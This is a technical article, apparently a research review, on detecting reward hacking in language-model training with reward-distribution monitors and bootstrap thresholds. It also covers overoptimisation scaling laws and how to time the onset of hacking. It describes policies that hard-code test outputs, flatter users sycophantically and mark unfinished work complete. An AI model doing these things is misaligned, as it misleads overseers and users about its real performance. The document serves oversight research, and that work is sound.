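An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as 1,000 time steps of running. Some time steps have much noisier rewards than others, so a simple average can hide a small but consistent fall in reward. The test therefore weights each step using the variances and correlations in the recorded episodes. The weights are 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards and 1 is a vector of ones. If the steps are independent, each weight is 1 divided by that step's variance.

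Suppose an episode has two independent steps with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the expected reward falls by 1 at both. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is about 0.2 standard deviations. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1.005, so the fall is about one standard deviation, five times as many as for the plain sum.

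Greenberg and Mannor prove that this is the most powerful test when the rewards are normally distributed and the expected reward falls by the same amount at every step. Without the normality assumption, it is still at least as powerful as a test on the plain average if it uses enough past episodes. They also propose a version for falls that affect only some steps, which adds up the lowest values after a similar adjustment for noise and correlation.

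To set the threshold, they use a procedure called BFAR, short for bootstrap for false alarm rate control:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the recorded ones and join them into a simulated run in which nothing has changed.
2. Apply every test at every point where the real monitor would apply it, and record the p-values.
3. Keep the smallest p-value from the run.
4. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that only 5% of the simulated runs have a smaller minimum.

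The real monitor raises an alarm when any p-value falls below this threshold. Because each simulated run includes all the checks, the procedure accounts for repeated testing and overlapping windows without a separate correction. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each episode.

They tested the method on three simulated control tasks, with 100 test runs for each scenario.

| Task | Steps per episode | Recorded episodes | Episodes per test run | Checks per episode |
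|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 10 |

In HalfCheetah, the monitor therefore made 2,000 checks per run, each covering both the last 5 and the last 50 episodes. When nothing had changed, about 5% of runs produced a false alarm, as intended. The rates were also close to 5% in the other two tasks. Calculating the thresholds took around 30 minutes on one processor core for each combination of task and statistic.

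The weighted tests detected many changes that standard ones missed. When Greenberg and Mannor increased the penalty for the agent's movements, their tests detected the fall in reward in every run, usually within a few episodes. In Pendulum, a test on the plain average missed the fall even when the penalty tripled. Weighting helps so much there because the variance differs between time steps by a factor of up to 100,000. In HalfCheetah, the shorter of the two windows quickly detected a 30% increase in the penalty, but detecting a 10% increase required the longer one.

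The weights can also make the test less reliable. When the researchers lengthened the pendulum's pole, some rewards fell but those with the largest weights rose slightly, so the test for a uniform fall did badly. A combination of three tests, including one on the plain average, performed reasonably well in every scenario, with BFAR setting a joint threshold for all three.

A Wasserstein monitor could use the same bootstrap with prompts in place of episodes. It would simulate a baseline and a full run of current windows, record the largest W1 in the run, and repeat this 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of these maxima would be the threshold for the whole run. This should work well for a deployed policy with a fixed reward model and a stable mix of prompts.

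During training, the bootstrap no longer represents a normal run. Greenberg and Mannor assume a fixed policy, so a run simulated from old episodes shows what would happen if the agent stopped learning. Scores rise in a healthy training run, so W1 would soon exceed a threshold that allows only for noise. Whole training runs judged clean would give a better reference, with the largest W1 in each run replacing a simulated maximum. By the same reasoning as for clean windows, a 5% false alarm rate per run would require 19 clean runs.

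### Weighing missed cases against needless pauses

There is no reason why 5% should be the right false alarm rate for every monitor. If an alarm only prompts someone to read a few responses, frequent false alarms may be acceptable. If it stops an expensive training run, they may not be. The best threshold depends on the costs of a needless pause and a missed case, and on how common exploits are:

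expected cost per run = needless pauses × cost of a pause + chance of an exploit × chance of missing it × cost of a missed case.

Suppose a monitor makes 20 checks per run, each with windows of 1,000 independent normal scores. One run in ten develops an exploit that raises scores by 0.15 standard deviations, and the monitor has one chance to detect it, after the window has filled with new scores. A needless pause counts as a loss of 1 unit. The table compares the three thresholds from the section on repeated checks when a missed exploit counts as a loss of 20 units and when it counts as 100.

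| Threshold | Needless pauses per run | Chance of missing the exploit | Expected cost, missed case costs 20 | Expected cost, missed case costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.14 | 0.05 | 37% | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.18 | 0.001 | 76% | 1.5 | 7.6 |

If missing an exploit is 20 times as bad as a pause, the middle threshold is best. If it is 100 times as bad, the lowest threshold is best, even though it causes one needless pause in an average run. The highest threshold is the worst in both cases because it misses most of the exploits.

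A developer can estimate the cost of a pause from idle computers and staff time. The other figures are much harder to estimate, because labelled cases of reward hacking are scarce and exploits vary in size. Repeating the calculation with several plausible values would show whether the choice of threshold changes. The example also includes only false alarms from sampling noise. During training, ordinary learning would cause more needless pauses, which favours a higher threshold or a different baseline.

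Making the response to an alarm less disruptive can help more than adjusting the threshold. Suppose an alarm at 0.09 leads someone to read a sample of responses while training continues, which counts as a loss of 0.05 units. If that person always recognises the exploit and a missed case counts as a loss of 20, the expected loss falls from 1.2 to about 0.25, well below the best result in the table. The monitor could still pause the run automatically at a higher threshold, much as rlwatch has separate levels for warnings and critical alerts.

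## Why a shift in reward does not by itself show reward hacking

A well-calibrated threshold limits how often the monitor raises an alarm when the scores have not shifted, so after an alarm the operator can be fairly confident that they have. If the operator has also ruled out a change in the prompts or the reward model, the policy must have changed. It may have improved, begun to exploit the reward model, or both, and adjusting the threshold cannot distinguish between these cases.

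### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The monitor's only input is the distribution of proxy scores in the two windows.
2. Genuine improvement and exploitation can produce the same distribution of proxy scores.
3. Therefore, no threshold on W1 can separate them without further assumptions.

W1 depends only on the scores in the two windows. If an honest run and a hacked run start from the same baseline and end with the same scores, W1 is the same for both, so any threshold flags both runs or neither. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. More data would not help, because the data look the same under either explanation. KS, PSI, KL divergence and rlwatch's variance alarm have the same limitation, as does any combination of them.

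W1 can also be the same for two runs with different reward distributions, such as one where rewards generally rise a little and one where a few rise a lot. A histogram would tell those runs apart, but not two runs whose distributions are identical.

The monitor is designed to compare only the distributions of reward scores, but an engineer can change that design. The log also contains the responses, and the order of the scores shows how quickly they changed. Of these two, only the responses add a new kind of measurement, because the speed of a change is still information about the scores.

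With pass/fail rewards, the pass rate determines the whole distribution, so two sets of responses with the same pass rate have identical reward distributions even if only one contains reward hacking. Other rewards can also give very different responses the same score, as with the valid proof and the fabricated argument that Wang and colleagues describe. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term implicit reward hacking for cases where the written reasoning completely hides a shortcut, so even a careful reader could miss it.

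When scores are finely graded, two distributions are unlikely to match exactly. But the monitor compares finite windows of scores, so it can't reliably distinguish distributions that differ by less than the sampling noise.

Even a direct measure of task progress doesn't always identify an exploit. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), an agent reports on fictional orders, and its proxy score is the share of orders in its report that it marks as complete. True progress is the share of required orders with a correct entry. Suppose ten orders are required:

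- One agent reports only the five orders it handled correctly.
- Another reports all ten but marks five as complete without evidence.
- A third reports all ten with supporting records but enters five wrong quantities.

The paper includes three scripted episodes, each with a proxy score of 1 and true progress of 0.5, so the gap between the two is also the same. Yet in one episode the agent has only made mistakes, getting quantities wrong. To separate the episodes, the paper's method is to undo the suspected exploit and recompute the score. Restoring the missing orders or clearing the unsupported marks lowers the score to 0.5, while the score of the agent with wrong quantities stays at 1. Only this check separates the three episodes, and it still can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

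### A false alarm and a missed case

Suppose a reward model gives correct answers an average score of 2 and wrong answers an average of 0, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the baseline answers are correct, so the standard deviation of all the baseline scores is 1.41. Training then raises the share of correct answers to 70%. W1 is the change in share multiplied by the difference between the two averages, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, or 0.28 baseline standard deviations. With windows of 1,000 scores and a threshold of 0.12, the monitor raises an alarm even though the answers have improved.

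In another run, the share of correct answers stays at 50%, but the policy learns to write some of its wrong answers in a confident style that the reward model scores like correct ones. These make up a fifth of all answers. The scores have the same distribution as in the honest run, so the normalised distance is again 0.28. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would prevent the false alarm in the honest run but would also make the monitor miss the exploit.

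An exploit can also leave the reward distribution unchanged. Suppose a policy attempts 1,000 programming tasks and passes the tests on 600, all with honest solutions. Later it still passes 600, but only 200 of those solutions are honest and the other 400 exploit gaps in the tests. Because the pass rate is still 0.6, W1 is zero, as are KS, PSI and KL divergence, so no useful threshold on any of them could detect the change.

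The table compares three changes in a policy with pass/fail rewards, where only honest solutions count towards true reward.

| Change in the policy | Pass rate | Share of honest solutions | W1 | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves more tasks honestly | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Exploits the tests on tasks it used to fail | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Replaces honest solutions with exploits | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

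The only change that lowers true reward is also the only one with a W1 of zero.

A pass rate that stays at exactly 0.6 is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues argue that when two strategies earn the same reward, training favours the one that is easier or more reliable, which would explain why exploits replace honest solutions. But a more reliable strategy should also raise the pass rate, unless something such as harder tasks offsets the gain. Even a partial offset can make the change hard to detect. If the pass rate rises to 0.62 while the honest share falls to 0.2, the normalised distance is 0.04, barely above the noise floor of 0.036 for windows of 1,000 pass/fail scores.

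Wahi treats a rising proxy and falling performance on an independent measure as a sign of over-optimisation, but warns that this check misses some exploits, such as those present from the start. In the missed case above, the proxy doesn't rise.

### When W1 limits the change in true reward

A low W1 can be reassuring under one assumption. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein representation, also known as the dual form of W1, makes it precise. In symbols,

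W1 = max over f of |average of f(score) in the current window − average of f(score) in the baseline|,

where f can be any function that satisfies |f(s) − f(t)| ≤ |s − t| for all scores s and t.

Suppose true reward is a function of the score and changes by at most L for each point of score. Dividing that function by L gives one of the functions in the formula, so

|change in average true reward| ≤ L × W1.

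If human ratings change by at most 0.5 for each point of reward and the Wasserstein distance (W1) is 0.2, the average rating can't have changed by more than 0.1.

The bound requires a given score to mean the same quality in both windows. Let b(s) be the average true reward of baseline responses with score s, and c(s) the same average for current responses. The change in true reward is then the sum of two parts:

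- the average of b(s) over the current scores minus its average over the baseline scores, which is at most L × W1 in size;
- the average of c(s) − b(s) over the current scores, which W1 does not limit.

Exploitation changes the part that W1 doesn't limit. In the missed case, every baseline pass is honest, so b(1) = 1, but only a third of later passes are honest, so c(1) = 1/3. A fail is worth 0 in both windows. The pass rate stays at 0.6, so the part limited by W1 is zero, and the other part is 0.6 × (1/3 − 1) = −0.4, which is the entire fall in true reward.

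Honest learning can also change what a score means. In the false alarm example, an answer with a middling score is more likely to be correct once 70% of all answers are correct. The part of the true change limited by W1 is about +0.11 in both the honest run and the confident-style run. The other part is about +0.09 in the honest run and −0.11 in the confident-style run, so the true changes are 0.2 and 0.

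Even when a score keeps its meaning, W1 doesn't show whether true reward rose or fell. Quality might rise with the score up to a point and then decline, for instance if extra length helps at first but later becomes padding. An operator can estimate this relationship only over the range of scores in the baseline, and training tends to push the policy towards higher scores.

### Genuine and exploitative answers at high scores

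In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted genuine and exploitative responses among those with a reward above 0.85. The exploits they studied were needless length, code gaming (such as hard-coding the outputs a test expects), and sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

| Setting | Genuine | Exploitative | Exploitative share |
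|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Length | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 | 99% |

They call this region a "reward-blind zone", where the reward does little to separate the two groups, and say the overlap is greatest for code gaming.

The counts don't support that claim. Of the 305 code responses that scored above 0.85, 303 were exploits, but whether a high score is a sign of exploitation also depends on how many responses of each kind scored lower, which these counts leave out. If the full sample contained 310 responses of each kind, 98% of the exploits and 0.6% of the genuine responses would have scored above 0.85, and the score would distinguish them extremely well. If it contained 3,030 exploits and 20 genuine responses, 10% of each would have scored above 0.85, and a score above that threshold would not help distinguish them.

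The code-gaming counts also cannot show how well the score separates responses within the high range, because two genuine responses are too few for a comparison. The counts show that exploits were far more common than genuine responses in that range, which is different from showing a large overlap.

Beigi and colleagues also compared 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with rewards above 0.85. The average rewards were 0.91 and 0.89, respectively. The researchers acknowledge that the groups are similar by construction, since selecting only high scores removes most of the difference the reward could have shown. The comparison still shows that many exploits score as high as good answers. GPT-4 judged the same responses from their text and gave the genuine ones an average of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34, so the text contained information that the reward did not reflect.

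These results support the premise that good and exploitative responses can receive the same score, but the full distribution of scores may still be informative. In a setting like the code-gaming one, a sudden increase in rewards above 0.85 would be a good reason to inspect the responses.

### A matched comparison in Wordle

The blog post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* compares hacked and honest policies, built from one small language model, that play the word game Wordle. A player has six guesses to find a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right position, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong position. The proxy reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. The true score gave credit for solving the game, and more credit for using fewer guesses.

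| Policy | Average proxy | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.390 | 0.245 |
| Honest improver | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Hacker HF | 0.521 | 0.047 |
| Hacker HL3 | 0.522 | 0.141 |
| Hacker HL5 | 0.527 | 0.207 |

The honest improver and the three hackers have almost the same average proxy score, although their true scores range from 0.047 to 0.527. The figures come from several rounds of evaluation, so small differences mean little. The average proxy score rose by 0.126 to 0.137 from the starting policy, so W1 is at least that large in each case. The post doesn't report the full distributions, so the exact distances are unknown.

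HL5 also shows how much the verdict depends on the measure of true reward. It solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53% for the starting policy, so the solve rate alone would have suggested an improvement. But it took longer to solve them, and its true score fell by 0.038. That fall is small and somewhat uncertain. An earlier reward-hacking policy's true score had fallen by 0.051, but the fall disappeared in two repetitions with a more precise evaluation. The author reran HL5's recipe and got identical results, which confirms that the code is reproducible but doesn't test the effect of a different random seed.

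The main experiment tested whether logs from an existing policy could reveal that a new policy was hacking. The author recorded 2,000 games and gave each one an importance weight. For each guess in a game, the program divides the new policy's probability of making that guess by the existing policy's probability. The product of these ratios is the game's weight. If a few games carry nearly all the weight, the logs contain little information about the new policy.

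A hacked policy could stand out only because it plays very differently, so the experiment needed an honest policy about as far from the original as the hacked one. The author adjusted the randomness of this control's guesses until the variance of its weights was 0.84 times that of HL5. The control played better than the logging policy, with a true score of 0.347 against 0.256.

None of the six diagnostics compared on 20 subsets of the logs met the criterion for being specific to hacking. The diagnostics were the effective number of games, the entropy of the weights, the share of weight held by the top 1% of games, the estimated proxy reward, the largest weight and the variance of the weights. To meet the criterion, a diagnostic had to correlate more strongly with the estimated gap between proxy and true score than with the variance, by a margin of 0.15. The effective number of games came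 closest, with a correlation of 0.44, but it needed 0.50.

Three of the diagnostics did separate HL5 from the control in every comparison. But there was only one policy of each kind, so any difference between the two policies could have caused the separation. The specificity test was also weak, because it estimated HL5's gap from the same unreliable weights.

Another measure, how often a policy chooses words that the logging policy would almost never choose, looked more promising. It was at most 5% for the honest policies and 15% to 16% for the three hackers tested. But it was 12% for the retracted hacker, whose true score had barely changed, so the measure may reflect unusual play as much as harm. The author calls it a candidate pattern and did not build an honest policy with unusual preferences or a hacker that uses ordinary words.

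The study used one model with 0.5 billion parameters, 156 possible words and a single seed for the log-based tests. All the hackers exploited the same proxy. They learned by imitating a scripted player because seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning had failed. Only one of the six diagnostics used the rewards, and none was a Wasserstein distance, so the result is only indirect evidence about a reward monitor.

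The matched control is still useful for testing a Wasserstein alarm. If researchers compared hacked runs with honest runs that had moved equally far in W1, the distance would be the same in both groups, so an alarm based on it alone would do no better than chance. A Wasserstein alarm can succeed only if hacked runs tend to move further than honest ones, or in more distinctive ways that other statistics can detect.

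### Large rewards at a small KL divergence

Higher scores can come from reward hacking even when the policy has barely changed from the starting model, so a small KL divergence between the two does not show that the shift behind an alarm is harmless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as the sum of true reward and an error, and show that whether this happens depends on how often extremely large errors occur.

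A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the starting model's proxy rewards have a heavy upper tail, a policy can raise the average proxy reward by any chosen amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small. If the true reward has a light tail, any gain in its average vanishes as the KL divergence approaches zero.

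The proof uses policies that make very high proxy scores slightly more common. Suppose a response from the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, for t of at least 1. Scores above 100 then occur once in a million responses. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time, but keeps the relative frequencies the same among responses above 100 and among the rest, raises the average proxy score by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy built the same way to produce scores above 10,000 once in 10,000 responses also raises the average by about 1.5, but at a KL divergence of only about 0.002.

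Because no quantile falls, W1 equals the increase in mean reward, which is about 1.5 for both policies. A reward monitor could therefore detect a change that a KL penalty hardly discourages, provided the exploit appears in the window of responses it checks. A window of 1,000 responses would contain about ten scores above 100 from the more frequent exploit. It would have less than a 10% chance of containing a score above 10,000 from the rarer exploit, so the monitor would usually miss that exploit.

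A very high score can come from either the error or the true reward. Suppose each score is the sum of a true reward and an independent error, where one has a standard normal distribution and the other has a heavy tail (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). Responses that score 10 have an average true reward of about 0.4 if the error is heavy-tailed, and about 9.6 if the true reward is. The distribution of scores is identical in both cases. A heavy-tailed true reward is realistic for some tasks, and Kwa and colleagues give the profits of a trading system as an example.

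The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. When Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. For one model, they searched for text with an unusually high reward. A policy that produced the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13, whereas the theorem describes large gains at a small divergence. They caution that the search covered a tiny share of all possible text and that future rewards could have heavier tails.

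Light tails do not guarantee good results either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward can grow without limit as the penalty weakens if true reward has no upper bound, true reward and error both have light tails, and the two are independent. They think real reward models violate the independence condition. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true quality. They are large only for mediocre responses, so the responses with extremely high scores have a true reward no better than average.

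### When speed, limits and shape are informative

Honest and hacked runs can produce identical reward distributions, but this does not show that they usually do. Real improvement tends to happen at a plausible speed, stay within plausible limits and produce a plausible distribution of rewards. A sudden jump, a score beyond what honest work could earn, an extreme tail or a second peak may therefore be good evidence of an exploit. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the operator can justify these assumptions about real improvement, which the shift alone does not supply.

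A sudden jump in reward is useful evidence of hacking if it is much more common in hacked runs than in clean ones. Suppose one run in ten is hacked, and rewards jump in 30% of hacked runs but only 2% of clean runs. Among 1,000 runs, 30 hacked and 18 clean ones would have a jump, so 63% of the runs with jumps would be hacked. If rewards jumped in 15% of clean runs instead, that figure would fall to 18%. An operator needs comparable clean runs to estimate these rates.

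Reward can rise quickly without reward hacking. For example, if a policy learns to write its answer where an automatic checker looks for it, answers that were already correct start to pass, and the pass rate can rise within a few training steps.

Exploits don't always cause a jump in reward either. In the training runs of Beigi and colleagues, the proxy reward for code gaming rose sharply once the model learned to exploit the tests. With sycophancy, the proxy reward and true performance moved together for a long time before diverging. With length, true performance peaked early and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. A rule that flagged only jumps would probably have caught the code gaming but could easily have missed the other two.

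In one of the Wordle runs, the exploitation was temporary. The training reward added up the points from every guess, so longer games earned more. Partway through training, games averaged 6.00 guesses and the reward reached 2.750. By the end, the average had fallen to 3.75 guesses and the reward to 1.731. An alarm at the peak would have correctly identified a period of exploitation, even though the final policy did not meet the author's criteria for hacking.

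A known limit on the honest score can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose every window covers the same 1,000 tasks, 200 of which have no valid solution. An honest policy can then pass at most 80%. If the baseline pass rate is 60%, honest improvement can't produce a W1 above 0.2. A rise to 85% gives a W1 of 0.25, and at least 50 of the 850 passes must be illegitimate. A W1 threshold of 0.2 therefore separates some hacked runs from every honest one, as long as the monitor checks that the pass rate went up. The threshold still misses any exploit that keeps the pass rate at or below 80%. Learned reward models rarely have such a limit, because nobody knows the highest score a truly excellent answer would receive.

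An extreme tail in the reward distribution suggests an exploit when there is good reason to think true quality can't vary that much. For example, answers to a simple factual question can't differ enormously in usefulness, so a score ten standard deviations above the rest is more likely to be an error. The same score would be less suspicious for a task with rare, very large successes, such as trading.

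A second peak in the reward distribution is informative when clean runs on the same prompts have only one and the exploit earns scores that honest responses seldom reach. Many tasks naturally produce two peaks, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, and honest learning moves responses from the lower peak to the higher. Exploits that score like correct answers also fall in the higher peak. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, exploitative responses grew to between 26% and 42% of the policy's outputs, but many had the same rewards as genuine ones, so even a large group of exploits can fail to form its own peak.

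## How early an alarm can come

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the policy's responses get worse, while developers can still fix the reward model or stop the run. Its lead time is how many training steps it comes before a measured fall in true reward. If the fall begins at step 300, an alarm at step 260 has a lead time of 40 steps, and one at step 320 has a lead time of −20 steps.

### Onset and false alarms

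Measurements of true reward are noisy and infrequent, so it is rarely obvious when true reward starts to fall. Researchers need a rule for choosing the onset, the step at which they take reward hacking to have begun. The choice of rule can determine whether an alarm counts as early or late.

Lead time also means little without a false alarm rate. An alarm that always goes off at step 1 has the longest possible lead time and never misses a case, but it flags every clean run too. Even a random alarm can have a long lead time. If it has a 1% chance of going off at each step and hacking begins at step 300, it would go off before the onset in 95% of hacked runs, with an average lead time of about 215 steps. It would also go off within the first 300 steps of 95% of clean runs.

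*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a lead time of about 40 steps for a score based on probing the model for precursors of hacking. The score crosses 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking begins near step 164, when a quarter of responses combine a high proxy reward with a true reward close to zero. The paper calls its threshold descriptive. Both crossing points come from curves averaged over several runs, so the lead time in a single run could be quite different.

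### How proxy and true reward diverge

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons, then optimised a policy from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

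The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For training with PPO, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly further gains shrink. One value of α worked for every size of proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold score peaked.

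They also studied best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The formula for this case is d(α − βd). They chose it based on results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

These formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. The gold model is therefore an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, which Gao and colleagues list as the main limitation of their work. They also warn that the formulas may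 fail for more capable models that manipulate the proxy.

Later work supports the general pattern more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

The point at which optimisation stops helping also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

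σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. With p = 0.01, that happens at a KL divergence of 4.1 for 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data only about doubles the useful KL divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this general form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A reward monitor has no access to M or p through the scores.

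### One alarm, different onsets

A simplified version of the PPO formula shows how little the timing of a Wasserstein alarm can reveal about the timing of harm. Suppose the average proxy reward rises by exactly d, and the true reward changes by

d(1 − b ln d).

If no quantile of the proxy scores falls, W1 equals d. The true reward peaks where its slope, 1 − b − b ln d, is zero, which gives d = exp(1/b − 1). The peak is at about d = 4.5 for b = 0.4 and about d = 10.3 for b = 0.3.

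Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The table gives the onset in both runs under three possible rules, assuming d grows by 0.01 per step.

| Rule for the onset | Step when b = 0.4 | Step when b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain exceeds true gain by 1 | 261 | 302 |
| True reward peaks | 448 | 1,031 |
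| True reward falls below its starting value | 1,218 | 2,803 |

If we ignore the delay while the window fills, a W1 threshold of 2 triggers an alarm at step 200 in both runs. In the run with b = 0.4, the alarm comes 61, 248 or 1,018 steps before the onset, depending on the rule used to define the onset. The rule that gives 1,018 steps matches Laidlaw's definition if the starting policy is the base policy.

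If onset is defined as the peak in true reward, the lead time is 248 steps for b = 0.4 and 831 steps for b = 0.3. The lead time is longer in the second run only because true reward peaks later. The monitor receives the same distances in both runs and raises its alarm at the same step. With b = 0, true reward rises as fast as the proxy and never peaks, but the alarm still goes off at step 200.

Changing the threshold moves the alarm by the same amount in every run:

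| W1 threshold | Alarm | Lead time when b = 0.4 | Lead time when b = 0.3 | When b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Step 12 | 436 | 1,019 | False alarm |
| 2 | Step 200 | 248 | 831 | False alarm |
| 6 | Step 600 | −152 | 431 | False alarm |

The lowest threshold has the longest lead times only because it goes off almost immediately. Even measuring true reward directly at step 200 would barely help predict when it will peak, since the two runs have similar gains at that step (1.45 and 1.58) but peak 583 steps apart.

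Real proxy scores may contain more information than this example allows. Gao and colleagues found that average proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but they couldn't find a satisfactory fit for the scores. The proxy curves also differed somewhat between reward models, and averages don't show how the shape of the distribution changes. In their experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so a fixed W1 threshold would trigger at a smaller d. They caution that the penalty's effect may depend on the training settings.

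### Finding the onset in rubric-based training

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment in which researchers can measure when reward hacking begins. It uses rubric-based training, where a language model judges each response against written criteria. One judge scores the response on the criteria. A second judge introduces a deliberate flaw by adding a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The first judge's score alone is the "clean" reward, which stands in for true reward.

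Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained in four runs on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and four on health questions from HealthBench. The four runs on each dataset gave a bonus for particular words, a tone, a format or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

To count as the onset, a step had to meet two conditions, both smoothed over five steps:

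- The average proxy reward exceeds the average clean reward by at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
- The rewarded feature appears in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the responses with a proxy reward of 0.99 or more.

A gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all responses receive the bonus. The researchers applied all 12 combinations of these thresholds and took the most common result as the reference onset. In the VerInstruct format run, the onset ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds, so an alarm at step 350 could be 49 steps late or 93 steps early.

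The reference onset marks when a shortcut spreads, but the shortcut may not make the policy worse than it was before training. On the HealthBench benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4. The model that exploited the word bonus scored 44.4, and the one that exploited the tone bonus scored 43.2. If the benchmark stands in for true reward, those two runs don't meet Laidlaw's definition of hacking, although training would have worked better without the bonuses. The self-praise model scored 36.1, below the untrained model, and all three VerInstruct models also scored below the untrained model on an instruction-following benchmark.

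The researchers then built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It has access to the prompts, responses, criteria and proxy scores, but not the clean reward. It compares early and late responses, hypothesises what the shortcut is, measures how common it is at various training steps and narrows down when it began.

They compared it with two simpler, fixed monitors. Both read three responses, including the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and one also received the proxy scores.

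| Run | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Fixed monitor | Fixed monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed | Missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed | Missed |
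| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |

The better of two RHDA versions, shown here, was off by 20 steps on average, and four of its six estimates fell within the reference range. Versions of Claude Code, a general coding agent, were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. RHDA analysed each log after training had finished, so its estimate of step 454 for an onset at step 460 doesn't mean it could have given six steps' warning. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison gives no false alarm rate.

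Access to the proxy scores did not improve the fixed monitor. Both versions missed the same three runs, and on the other three the total error was 217 steps without scores and 300 with them. Estimates varied so much between repeated trials that this difference may be due to chance. These results are weak evidence about a Wasserstein monitor, which would compare hundreds of scores with a baseline instead of reading a few scores alongside the responses.

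It can be hard to tell whether an early alarm is correct. In the VerInstruct self-praise run, for example, the fixed monitor without scores placed the onset at step 332, which is 146 steps before the reference onset. That could be an early warning or a false alarm that happened to precede real hacking. To tell which, someone would have to check whether the responses at step 332 already contained the shortcut.

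Some information about the onset may be available before hacking starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how strongly each rewarded feature was associated with good clean scores over the first 60 steps. On both datasets, hacking began earlier when this association was stronger, though there were only three hacked runs per dataset. *SimHack* (2026) predicts the onset without carrying out the training run. Its simulator had a median error of 11.3% on a dataset of 325 coding runs. The study also found that the onset depends on the training settings and chance, as well as on the model's initial tendency to hack.

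### Distances between policies

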